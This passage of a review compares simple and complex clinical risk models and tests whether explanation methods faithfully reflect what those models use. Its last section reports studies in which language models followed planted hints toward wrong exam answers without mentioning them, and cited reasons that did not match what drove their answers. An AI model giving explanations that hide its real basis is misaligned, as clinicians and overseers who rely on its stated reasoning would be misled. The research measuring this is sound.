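| Logistic regression | 0.896 | 0.894 | 0.98 | 6,508 | 69% | 7.6 |
| Random forest | 0.993 | 0.886 | 0.95 | 8,696 | 71% | 7.2 |
| XGBoost | 0.908 | 0.893 | 0.97 | 5,911 | 67% | 7.5 |
| Neural network | 0.909 | 0.890 | 0.88 | 5,465 | 64% | 7.2 |
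| Average of the four | 0.975 | 0.900 | 1.04 | 6,599 | 71% | 7.8 |

On the later admissions, the best and worst C statistics differed by only 0.014. The average of the four models had the highest, as averages often do, because some of the individual errors cancel out. Compared with the regression alone, it would have flagged about 15 more clots in 18 months and raised 91 more alerts. To catch those roughly ten extra clots a year, the hospital would have to keep four models running, two of them on an external cloud system.

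The random forest's 0.993 in training reflects overfitting. A forest's trees often keep splitting until each branch holds very few patients, and about two-thirds of the trees will have included any given training patient. When the forest scores that patient, most of its trees have already been fitted to her outcome, which is not true for new patients. Ko and colleagues estimated the forest's true performance from the training data alone, using a resampling method that corrects for this, and got 0.884. The later admissions gave 0.886, so the forest did not deteriorate between the two periods. Its training score did not measure how well it would predict, and reporting only training scores would have made it look clearly better than the other models.

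Ko and colleagues calculated the calibration slope by fitting a line that relates the log odds of the actual outcome to the log odds each model predicted. The neural network's slope was 0.88, well below the ideal of 1, which means its predictions were too spread out. The line also has an intercept, which shifts all the risks up or down. Together, the slope and intercept give an estimated true rate for each predicted risk. Among patients with a predicted risk of 1%, the estimated true rate was about 1.3% for the regression model and about 2.0% for the neural network.

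All five models underestimated the risk of clots for such patients, partly because clots became more common after the training period. The hospital could correct much of this error by refitting the final probabilities. Until it did, the network's low estimates would leave more patients with a true risk above 2% below the alert threshold. The network raised the fewest alerts of the five models and missed the most clots.

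The flexible methods had plenty of data. The team calculated that a regression with 82 predictors needed at least 26,523 admissions, and they had five times as many. The data may have contained few patterns that the regression missed. The five most important inputs in both the regression and XGBoost were yes-or-no facts: a central line, an abnormal heart rhythm, a fluid or electrolyte disorder, low blood oxygen and pneumonia. A flexible method cannot fit a curve to a yes-or-no input, so it can improve on a single weight only by finding interactions between inputs. The team had earlier tried adding interactions with age and with a history of cancer to the regression, and found no benefit.

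Ko and colleagues include the developers of VTE-AI, the regression that the hospital plans to test in a randomised trial, so they have an interest in the result. It also comes from a single hospital. But they chose widely used methods, withheld no inputs from those methods and tested the models on later patients.

A second large comparison shows that the ranking of models can change from one test to another. Aslam and colleagues compared a LASSO regression, a random forest and a neural network designed to use the order and timing of events. Each model predicted emergency hospital admission within 12 months for older patients in English primary care. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, the forest had the highest AUROC at 0.734, followed by the network at 0.712 and the regression at 0.705. On 63,347 patients held back for the final test, the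 regression had the highest AUROC at 0.733, followed by the forest at 0.710 and the network at 0.702.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the cross-validation and final test results, because the cross-validation scores varied by less than 0.005 between rounds. The difference may arise because the team refitted the regression and the forest for the final test, with extra weight on the patients who went to hospital. A reader who saw only one set of results would draw the opposite conclusion from the one the other set supports.

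The regression's advantage in calibration is also less clear than the recommendation to use it suggests. Its calibration slope of 0.82 was the closest to 1, compared with 0.76 for the forest and 0.39 for the network. But its average gap between predicted and observed risk was the largest, at 0.013 compared with 0.009 for the forest and 0.008 for the network. The regression is also readable only in principle, because the LASSO kept 548 weights.

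### Models that use the whole history

Complex models do best when the input is a long sequence of events. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025) pretrained a family of models called EHR-FM, the largest with 2.4 billion parameters, on the records of more than five million patients in Taiwan and the United States. They then adapted the models to predict 11 diseases a year ahead, including six cancers, stroke and heart failure, and compared them with XGBoost and LightGBM models fitted to counts of medical codes.

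In the US data, the largest model averaged an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.858 for LightGBM and 0.815 for XGBoost. The gap was narrower in Taiwan, where the three models averaged 0.950, 0.934 and 0.911, respectively. The smallest EHR-FM, with 160 million parameters, performed similarly to the largest, reaching 0.901 in the US and 0.951 in Taiwan.

Part of the advantage seems to come from the order and timing of events, which counts omit. A version of the small model without pretraining still averaged 0.884 in the US, more than either set of trees. When Sun and colleagues removed the markers for the time between visits, the AUROC for breast cancer fell from 0.918 to 0.903. They did not include a logistic regression, so the study shows the foundation model's advantage only over other models that people can't interpret.

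*Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (Park, Pang and colleagues, 2025) lets readers see how much of a gap in accuracy comes from the model and how much from the data. The researchers used All of Us, a US research programme with more than 865,000 participants, to predict cancer from records that stop three years before diagnosis. The table gives AUROCs for XGBoost and two foundation models, CEHR-GPT and MOTOR.

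| Cancer | XGBoost, diagnoses only | XGBoost, with drugs, procedures and demographics | CEHR-GPT, same data | MOTOR, with laboratory data and other observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.794 | 0.866 | 0.883 | 0.901 |
| Prostate | 0.884 | 0.942 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Colorectal | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.878 |
| Lung | 0.770 | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.869 |
| Ovarian | 0.751 | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
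| Pancreatic | 0.655 | 0.732 | 0.796 | 0.845 |
| Liver | 0.846 | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.933 |
| Stomach | 0.637 | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.798 |

Giving XGBoost more kinds of data raised its AUROC by 0.056 on average. Replacing it with CEHR-GPT on the same data added another 0.035. MOTOR added 0.026 more, but it also received laboratory data that the others lacked, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the model itself. The gain from CEHR-GPT varied by cancer type. It was tiny for prostate cancer, slightly negative for ovarian cancer and largest for stomach cancer, where the confidence intervals are wide and overlap.

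Comparisons that include a logistic regression can show bigger gaps. In *CEHR-XGPT*, Pang, Park and colleagues (2025) tested one on six tasks, using counts of medical codes from Columbia University's hospital in New York. The best pretrained model beat it on all six, by 0.029 to 0.090 in AUROC. In predicting stroke within a year of a first diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, the regression reached 0.705 and the best pretrained model 0.783. But the regression ran on the software's default settings, so the study can't show how much better a carefully built one would have done. The study also didn't test boosted trees.

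A different Columbia team made a tougher comparison. In *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) pretrained six foundation models of about 120 million parameters each on the hospital's 6.7 million patients, and again on MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. For each of 14 tasks, they also fitted four conventional models, two of them logistic regressions, and compared the foundation models with the best of the four. Some of the conventional models used the lowest and highest values in several time windows as well as plain counts.

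MOTOR had the best discrimination, with an average rank of 1.8 across the Columbia tasks, where 1 is best, compared with 3.6 for the best conventional model. CEHR-GPT was just ahead of the conventional model at 3.4, and the other four foundation models were behind it. On calibration, the conventional model ranked ahead of MOTOR at Columbia, 3.0 to 4.7, and the two tied in the Boston data. Ranks don't show the size of a gap, and the team notes that the differences in calibration were small with 100,000 labelled patients. The foundation models performed more evenly across groups defined by sex, race and how often patients used the hospital.

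### The EHRSHOT benchmark

Most of these studies use private records, so other groups can't rerun them. In *EHRSHOT*, Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) released a public dataset of the coded histories of 6,739 Stanford patients, with 15 prediction tasks in four groups: hospital outcomes such as a long stay, abnormal laboratory results, new diagnoses within a year, and findings on chest X-rays. They also published CLMBR, a transformer with 141 million parameters that they had pretrained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. They compared it with LightGBM trained on counts of codes, in which a specific diagnosis also counts towards the broader categories above it.

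The benchmark focuses on training with very few labelled patients, where CLMBR has a clear advantage. With all the training labels, CLMBR leads on hospital outcomes, but models trained on counts do as well or better on several of the new diagnoses. Wornow and colleagues also trained a logistic regression and a random forest on the same counts, and both performed about as well as LightGBM.

One plausible reason for the split is that a long stay or a transfer to intensive care depends on how the patient's recent days unfolded, which a sequence model can use. A new diagnosis of high blood pressure depends more on risk factors that accumulate slowly, which a count captures well. The frequency of the outcome may matter too. In the Columbia benchmark, the foundation models gained little for stroke and a form of leukaemia, two conditions that affected fewer than 1% of patients. Jeanselme and colleagues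 suspect that pretraining discards information about rare conditions. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network to a task, did not reliably close the gap.

In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) compared three methods on eight EHRSHOT tasks. The first grouped diagnoses and drugs into 388 broad categories, counted each category separately for the last year and for all earlier years, and gave the 776 counts to LightGBM or to TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables. The second was CLMBR. In the third, a language model summarized each patient's history for the task at hand, and a smaller text model made the prediction from the summary.

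Some patients had several hospital visits and therefore several labels, so Gao and colleagues compared the models once using each patient's earliest label and once using the latest. With the earliest labels, the count-based models had the highest AUROC on five tasks and the language models on three. They excluded readmission from the second comparison because it was too rare among the latest labels. On the remaining seven tasks, the count-based models had the highest AUROC on four, the language models on two and CLMBR on one.

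A count of wins is a crude result because it leaves out the margins. The test groups also contain few patients with the rarer diseases, 40 with pancreatic cancer and 19 with lupus. With 19 affected patients, a measured AUROC of 0.75 could easily be 0.13 too high or too low. Gao and colleagues also used the best variant from each family, which favors families with more variants.

Newer pretrained models have also done better on the new diagnoses. Pang and colleagues report that CEHR-XGPT, trained at Columbia, did better on them than any other model then on the public leaderboard, including the count-based ones. Sun and colleagues' EHR-FM models also beat CLMBR on the six new diagnoses, although CLMBR, unlike EHR-FM, had trained on Stanford patients.

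### Models pretrained on tables and on text

TabPFN, which Gao and colleagues used, is a tabular foundation model that its developers trained on millions of artificial datasets. To make a prediction, the user gives it the whole training table together with the new patient, and it returns a probability in one step, with no fitting to the hospital's data. Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut (2026) report in *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* that version 2 performed best on tables of up to 10,000 rows and that version 3 accepts up to a million.

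A model like TabPFN-3 should help most where a hospital has few patients, and the results in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) fit that. TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 against XGBoost's 0.828 on a diabetes dataset and 0.901 against 0.885 on a heart disease dataset. XGBoost scored higher on the two intensive-care databases, with 0.819 against 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 against 0.759 on eICU.

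*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) compares logistic regression with TabPFN on nine small and medium-sized public datasets. The gaps are small except on a kidney dataset, where regression reached an AUROC of only 0.688. For a hospital with a few thousand patients, a tabular foundation model is now a serious alternative to regression, but it is among the hardest models to interpret because each prediction depends on a large network and every row of the training table.

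Language models need the record as text, so researchers usually replace the codes with their names, list them by visit, and have the model convert the text into a long row of numbers. They then fit a logistic regression to those numbers. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) tests this approach on EHRSHOT. In *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026), a language model first reorganises the text according to a rubric. Both approaches end with a logistic regression, but it cannot be interpreted like an ordinary one because its inputs have no clinical meaning. The same is true of most tests of EHR foundation models, including those of Jeanselme and colleagues.

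Translating codes into words does not seem to help by itself. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BioMedLM and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on the same patients as EHR-FM. Qwen2.5 averaged an AUROC of 0.864 in the US, about the same as LightGBM, and 0.896 in Taiwan, lower than LightGBM. BioMedLM did worse than LightGBM in both countries. When the team trained EHR-FM on names instead of codes, the network soon memorised the names and had little left to learn.

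All of these language models are small by 2026 standards. Gao and colleagues generated their summaries with models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. Stronger models might write better summaries, so the even split on EHRSHOT is better evidence about the language models of 2024 than about what the approach can do.

### Why the studies disagree

A neural network trained from scratch needs many patients with the outcome, which helps explain why regression performed comparably in the small studies of 2016 and 2017. A pretrained network has already learned from millions of unlabelled records, so it needs few examples of the outcome. Jeanselme and colleagues varied the number of labelled patients from 100 to 100,000. The foundation models' advantage was largest with the fewest labels, except for rare conditions, and often shrank as the number of labels increased. A hospital with 100,000 labelled admissions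 for an outcome therefore has less reason to use a foundation model than one with 500, although the hospital with 500 may lack the staff to run one.

The difference in accuracy between simple and complex models also depends on the number and type of inputs. According to Ko and colleagues, methodologists generally accept that regression and machine learning perform alike when an outcome is well defined and its risk factors are few and known. Vanderbilt's 82 inputs fit that description. Park and colleagues found that the XGBoost models for cancer, which had about 27,000 inputs, generally did better than logistic regression. The readmission model of Caruana and colleagues, which used curves on almost 4,000 inputs, nearly matched boosted trees, while a plain regression was less accurate. Part of the accuracy lost with regression therefore comes from its use of straight lines.

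A longer history helps a sequence model only if the order of events is informative. Aslam and colleagues suggest that the order added little information in their data. An older person's risk of an emergency admission over the next year depends mostly on their illnesses and medications, and their record may contain only a few events a year. The Taiwanese records covered up to 17 years of insurance claims.

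An expert can supply by hand much of what a network learns. Splitting counts into recent and older periods, grouping thousands of codes into a few hundred categories, or adding the lowest blood pressure of the day gives a regression some of the information that a sequence model would extract. Sometimes a single well-chosen input is enough. Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues (2026) note in *One Loss to Rule Them All* that the best simple guess for a patient's next laboratory result is the previous one, and that this guess has beaten both EHR foundation models and the language model GPT-4o. Choosing inputs takes expert time for every new outcome, and a foundation model saves that time even when it predicts no better.

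A study that skips this work favors the complex model. The 28-input regression of 2018 and the default-settings regression at Columbia are both weak baselines for this reason. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) makes a fairer comparison. Its regression and XGBoost models receive laboratory values as well as the fact that a test was ordered, and a creatinine result between the 70th and 80th percentiles is a different input from one above the 90th. The transformer therefore has no information that the other models lack. In *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the debate should shift from the type of model to the quality of the data.

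Finally, models with similar AUROCs can differ in ways that matter to patients. The AUROC gives equal weight to every part of the ranking, but a screening programme can act on only the top of the list. In predictions of colorectal cancer in Taiwan, LightGBM had an AUROC of 0.910 and the largest EHR-FM had 0.907. But when Sun and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of people without the disease, LightGBM found 30% of the cancers and EHR-FM found 62%.

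Among 100,000 people of whom 720 will develop the cancer, roughly the rate in the study, each model would raise about 990 false alarms, but LightGBM would find about 214 of the cancers and EHR-FM about 445. On four of the six cancers in the Taiwanese data, LightGBM had the higher AUROC but the largest EHR-FM had the higher area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to correct alerts among the patients ranked at highest risk.

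## Tests of methods that explain complex models

Researchers can test a post hoc explanation method without clinicians by changing a patient's record and checking whether the model's prediction changes as the explanation implies. They call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model responds to. An explanation can look medically sensible without being faithful, and a faithful one can look strange if the model has learned something strange.

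### How the methods work

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates the complex model for one patient at a time. The software makes many altered copies of her record, each with some inputs removed, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the predictions, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily:

prediction ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

Each z is 1 if the copy keeps that input and 0 if it doesn't, so φ₁ is roughly what the first input adds to this patient's prediction. A rule of thumb sets how fast the weight falls with distance, and a different rule can give a different explanation.

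Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) treats the inputs as players and the gap between this patient's prediction and the average prediction as the winnings. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

F is the full set of inputs, S is a group of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the inputs in S. The sum runs over every possible S. It equals the change in the prediction when input i is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs one by one. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

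The number of groups doubles with each added input, so a model with 25 inputs, like VTE-AI, has about 34 million. Kernel SHAP therefore samples some of the groups and fits a weighted sum to them, as LIME does, but it weights the groups so that the result approaches the Shapley values. For boosted trees and random forests, TreeExplainer uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact values quickly.

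Gradient methods need access to the inside of a neural network. They use the gradient, which is the rate at which the prediction changes when one input changes slightly. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a reference record, for example one with average values, to the patient's actual record, and multiplies the total change in each input by its average gradient along the way. Like Shapley values, the results add up to the difference between two predictions, here the patient's and the reference record's.

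Attention weights exist only in models with attention layers, such as transformers. In these layers, each event in a record takes in information from the other events, and the weights, which add up to 1, set how much comes from each. A high weight shows only that information passed through one layer, and later layers may discard it, so the weights don't reliably rank events by their effect on the prediction. They also don't show whether an event raised or lowered the risk. In 2021 Hila Chefer and colleagues proposed multiplying the weights by their gradients and combining the layers, so that a weight counts only as far as it affects the prediction.

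### Two correct answers for creatinine and urea

Most models can't run on an incomplete record, so when SHAP evaluates a group of inputs, it has to fill in the ones left out. The interventional version fills them with values from other patients, regardless of the known inputs. The conditional version uses values from patients who match this patient on the known inputs.

A hypothetical model returns 2 times creatinine and ignores urea. Both blood values rise when the kidneys fail, and in this example they always move together. If a patient's creatinine and urea are both one unit above average, the model's output for her is 2 above average.

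| Inputs the model knows | Output above average, interventional | Output above average, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Creatinine only | 2 | 2 |
| Urea only | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| **Shapley value of creatinine** | **2** | **1** |
| **Shapley value of urea** | **0** | **1** |

The versions differ only in the third row. If the software is given that urea is one unit high, the conditional version treats creatinine as high too, and the output rises by 2. Whichever measurement is added first is therefore credited with the whole rise, and averaging over the two orders gives each a credit of 1.

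A clinician who sees 2 for creatinine and 0 for urea could wrongly conclude that urea is unrelated to this patient's risk. In this hospital, urea is exactly as informative as creatinine, so a model that used only urea would have predicted just as well. A clinician who sees 1 for each could wrongly conclude that the model uses urea. If the laboratory then reported that the urea result was a mistake, she would expect the output to fall by 1, but it wouldn't change. If the creatinine result was the mistake, the output would fall by 2 instead of the expected 1. Neither explanation shows that lowering the patient's creatinine would help the patient.

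The interventional version seems better for checking what a model does, since it gives no credit to inputs the model ignores. Its drawback is that it runs the model on patients who don't exist, such as one with high creatinine and normal urea. This is harmless if the model is a weighted sum, but a flexible model can give arbitrary predictions for patients unlike those it was trained on.

Researchers often publish Shapley values without testing them. In *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, Adisa (2026) used 415,231 admissions from MIMIC-IV and calculated Shapley values for all 62,285 patients in the test set. The number of admissions in the previous 12 months had the highest average absolute value, 0.085, compared with 0.020 for the number of medications. These values were calculated for a LightGBM model, although XGBoost had the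 paper's best AUROC, 0.696. The model used no laboratory values, so it could not produce a Shapley value for creatinine, yet Adisa suggests that the explanations could lead to a kidney specialist referral for a patient flagged for high creatinine.

### Removing the inputs that a method ranks highest

The usual test of faithfulness deletes inputs and measures how much the prediction changes. Deleting the inputs that a method ranks as important should change the prediction a lot, and deleting those it ranks as unimportant should change it little. Researchers call the first change comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency.

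Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, ran both parts on MIMIC-IV. They trained three types of neural network to predict each of three outcomes, making nine models. The outcomes were death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The types were a transformer, a recurrent network (which reads events in order and keeps a running summary), and the same recurrent network with an attention layer added. The researchers explained about 1,000 randomly chosen cases with six methods and with a random ranking of the inputs. The table shows the number of models on which each method had the better combined score. Chefer's method works only on the six models with attention.

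| Method | Beat a random ranking | Beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer's gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM, a gradient method designed for language models | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT, a faster relative of Integrated Gradients | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

LIME, DeepLIFT and GIM each did worse than a random ranking on at least two models. A hospital that picked one of these methods without testing it could show doctors explanations no better than chance. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest LIME as a more efficient choice when SHAP takes too long. In this benchmark, LIME was faster, but SHAP was more faithful on seven of the nine models.

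The lead of gradient-weighted attention over Integrated Gradients is less certain. If the two were equally good, gradient-weighted attention would win at least four of six comparisons by chance about a third of the time. The length-of-stay transformer, where Chefer's method did poorly, was also only 24% accurate, against 58% for the other two.

The case for attention is stronger on speed. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality data would take 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 with LIME. Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and Chefer's method was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients, or around three hours in total. They conclude that LIME and Kernel SHAP are computationally infeasible for this kind of data. That is true for auditing a whole population, but Kernel SHAP would take only about eight seconds per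 patient (300 hours divided by 137,778), which a doctor could probably wait for.

They also suggest adding an attention layer to models that lack one, and report that this doesn't harm accuracy, but their results are more mixed. For death, the layer raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.687 to 0.696 but lowered the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.944. For ketoacidosis, the AUROC fell from 0.860 to 0.845. These losses are as large as some of the gaps between simple and complex models.

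Raw attention weights do worse than gradient-weighted ones. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on five networks trained on 48-hour intensive-care records. They scored each method by the average change in the prediction as they removed more of its top-ranked inputs. A random ranking scored 0.002 to 0.007, TimeSHAP (a version of SHAP for sequences) 0.009 to 0.029, and Integrated Gradients 0.031 to 0.067. They could measure attention on four of the networks. It matched Integrated Gradients on two, but scored 0.019 against 0.051 on the third and 0.016 against 0.067 on the fourth.

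Yeo and colleagues also tested plausibility by measuring whether each method pointed to the measurements considered serious under SOFA, a standard severity score. The methods ranked differently on plausibility than on faithfulness. On one network, a method called WinIT agreed best with SOFA but was less than half as faithful as Integrated Gradients, so a committee that chose a method by whether its explanations made medical sense would have picked WinIT.

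Removal tests can mislead because deleting a blood test from a record also deletes the fact that a doctor ordered it, which can predict the outcome better than the result does. So a large change in the prediction may have little to do with the blood value. Yeo and colleagues mainly replaced each removed value with the patient's own nearest reading of the same variable. This keeps the record realistic, but a stable patient's nearest reading is almost the same, so the prediction will hardly change. Correlated inputs also cause problems. In the invented kidney model, replacing creatinine with its average changes the output by 2 and replacing urea changes nothing, so a removal test will always favour the interventional answer over the conditional one. That is reasonable for describing the model, but the test can't settle which answer a doctor should see.

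### Disagreement and rerunning

In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues introduced the term "disagreement problem" for conflicts between explanation methods. They interviewed data scientists who use these methods and measured, for example, how many of the top inputs two methods had in common for the same prediction. Popular methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered, in what order, and whether they raised or lowered the prediction. The data scientists had no principled way to choose between methods and often used a favourite.

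Some disagreement is unavoidable because the methods measure different things, as the two versions of SHAP do. It still matters in a hospital, because if one method attributes a sepsis alert to lactate and another to age, the vendor can choose to show the doctor only the explanation that looks better.

LIME and Kernel SHAP can also produce different rankings for the same patient on different runs, because they draw their altered copies or groups at random. Fan and colleagues gave LIME 200 samples per explanation. If a record holds 1,000 events, the weighted sum has 1,000 unknown weights, and 200 samples are too few to determine them, so the ranking depends heavily on which samples the software drew. Using more samples makes the ranking steadier but takes longer. The benchmark doesn't report how much the rankings moved between runs, a figure a hospital would need before printing a LIME explanation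 in a patient's notes. Integrated Gradients, attention and TreeExplainer involve no random draws once the user has fixed the reference values, so they return the same answer every time for the same model.

Padmanabhan and colleagues write that SHAP explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision threshold. Doctors are most likely to want explanations for these patients.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

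Some of these problems would remain with unlimited computing time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet two conditions. Their values add up to the gap between the prediction and a baseline, and their explanation of two models added together equals the sum of the two models' explanations. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, proves that for flexible models such as neural networks, a method that meets these conditions can give an input the same value whether the prediction rises or falls as that input increases.

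A Shapley value may not show whether changing an input would raise or lower the predicted risk. For example, suppose two models predict risk from potassium alone, and each has an average prediction of 10%. Both predict 14% for a patient with a potassium of 5.0. With a single input, the Shapley value is the prediction minus the average, so it is +4 points in both models. But at 5.0 the predicted risk is still rising with potassium in one model, while in the other it peaked at 4.8 and is now falling. A slightly lower potassium would therefore reduce the predicted risk in the first model and increase it in the second, but a doctor would see +4 for both.

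The theorems show that, for flexible models, the attribution alone isn't enough to determine what would happen if an input value changed. A rule that tried to infer this could be no better than guessing. Nothing in the attribution excludes such behavior, though the theorems don't show that typical models behave this badly. A simple remedy is to change the potassium value and run the model again. The problem doesn't arise for a logistic regression, because each input has one weight and pushes the risk in one direction.

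*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of inputs in order. The proof takes four lines, and the computer proof checker Lean has verified it. Suppose one model relies on creatinine and an equally accurate one relies on urea. A faithful ranking has to put creatinine first for one model and urea first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking method therefore has to give up one of the three properties, for example completeness, by declaring the two inputs tied.

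The paper also derives a theoretical ratio between the attributions of two such inputs. For boosted trees, this ratio is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the inputs' correlation, so at a correlation of 0.9 one input looks about five times as important as the other. For the LASSO, which can drop one of the pair, the ratio is infinite. A hospital that retrains its model each year could find that the top-ranked reason has switched from creatinine to urea with no change in its patients. Grouping such inputs as "kidney function" would avoid this but lose some detail.

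### Reading the internal features of record models

SHAP and related methods describe how a model's inputs relate to its outputs. Researchers have also tried to interpret the computations in between. A neural network represents each event in a record as a long list of numbers, none of which has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few features from a much larger learned set. Because only a few features are active at once, a person can look at the events that activate one of them and guess what it stands for.

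Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a 14.5-million-parameter model of hospital records. It converted the 384 numbers in the model's internal representation into 3,072 features, with 16 active at a time. Near the input, 46% of the features responded to a single code, while deeper in the network the average feature responded to about 30. One feature combined a raised troponin, a sign of heart damage, with a high white cell count. Another combined three kinds of drug used to sedate ventilated patients.

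Methods that explain complex models can reveal faults in the data. *TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 7,712 features of a small transformer trained on the diagnoses of 502,383 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. One feature responded almost entirely to self-reported illnesses dated 1 July, which the database had filled in because the true date was missing. When the researchers moved these events to 15 June, the feature switched off every time. When they moved other events to 1 July, it switched on in 91% of cases. A model that relies on this date may predict less well in a hospital that fills in missing dates differently. The asthma rule and the faulty heart rate curve were similar problems found in readable models, but this one was found in a neural network.

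A feature that responds to acid reflux will tend to appear in patients with gastritis because reflux patients often have gastritis. To avoid reading too much into such overlaps, Antal and colleagues compared each feature's activity with the activity expected from its diagnoses. Gastritis accompanied 99.6% of one reflux feature's activity, against an expected 31.2%, so the network does seem to represent reflux with gastritis separately.

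Other researchers would probably not find the same features. Sainsbury and colleagues trained their autoencoder three times with different random starting points, and only 21% of the deeper features recurred. In the UK Biobank model, 53% recurred in at least two of three runs and 37% in all three. The teams matched features by different rules, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but in both cases most features did not appear in every run. Features tied to a single diagnosis were the most stable but also the least informative.

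Evidence that the features drive predictions is weak to moderate. Sainsbury and colleagues switched off features linked to a high INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, and checked whether the model still linked the drug warfarin, which raises INR, to a higher INR. In three of four experiments the effect was larger than the average effect of switching off random features, but it never fell outside the range that random features produced. Antal and colleagues raised the model's score for asthma by adding the asthma feature, but this also raised it at points in the record where the diagnosis was something else.

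Using the features in place of the network's own numbers can also reduce accuracy. For deaths after the first 48 hours in MIMIC-IV, a regression on Sainsbury's features had an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.914 for a regression on the network's own numbers. A regression on plain counts of codes reached 0.864, so for that task the counts were a more accurate readable input than the features, and they don't require a neural network. On a database from 208 other US hospitals, the loss was much smaller, with an AUROC of 0.871 for the features and 0.880 for the network's own numbers.

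Antal and colleagues showed how to rewrite a logistic regression on a network's internal values exactly as a weighted sum of features, leaving every prediction unchanged. In a model for treatment-resistant depression, the ten features they displayed included anxiety, back pain and obesity, but also one for diagnoses recorded between 1997 and 2005. The model's AUROC was only 0.643, against 0.625 for a regression on hand-built summaries of patients' histories.

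Yeo and colleagues built an autoencoder whose features each cover certain variables over certain hours. A language model labeled the features, and four clinicians rated the plausibility of 30 labels at 4.1 to 4.4 out of 5. The method had the highest faithfulness score on four of the five networks. The hourly windows make the features readable but added almost nothing to faithfulness. Removing the labels eliminated most of the method's advantage in side-by-side comparisons of written explanations.

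### The reasons that language models give

Language models can also make predictions from a patient's record and will write out reasons for them if asked. The obvious test of these reasons is to delete a fact the model cited and ask again.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested the explanations that ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave for their answers to 100 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to quote the words in the question behind each step of its reasoning. The researchers blacked out one quotation at a time, and the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. In a second test, they added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The models followed it in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of those cases, and the other two models almost never did.

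The hint result is more damaging than the deletion result. Exam questions contain many redundant clues, so deleting one may not change the answer even if it was a real reason for it. If a patient has a fever, a stiff neck and a typical rash, a good doctor would still diagnose meningitis with any one of these deleted, even though all three were among her reasons.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 questions. Deleting a concept the model had cited changed its answer 23% of the time. This happened less often when the original answer was right (21%) than when it was wrong (40%), which Bolla and colleagues take as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But easy questions with many clues would produce the same pattern, and so would plain inconsistency. A model that gives different answers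 when asked the same question twice will also often change its answer after a deletion, whatever the researchers delete. Deletions did change answers most often where the models were least consistent. The cited reasons also varied, which is more worrying. When a model answered the same question ten times, any two runs shared between 3% and 14% of the cited concepts on average, depending on the model.

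Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, use a better design. They measure the effect of every concept in a question, including those the model never mentions, and ask each version of the question 50 times to limit the influence of any single changed answer. Their score is the correlation between how much a concept affects the answer and how often the model cites it. On 30 exam questions, the score was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with wide margins of error. In one question about a young woman who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer most, but Claude never cited it. Claude cited her vital signs every time, though they had only about a fifth as much effect.

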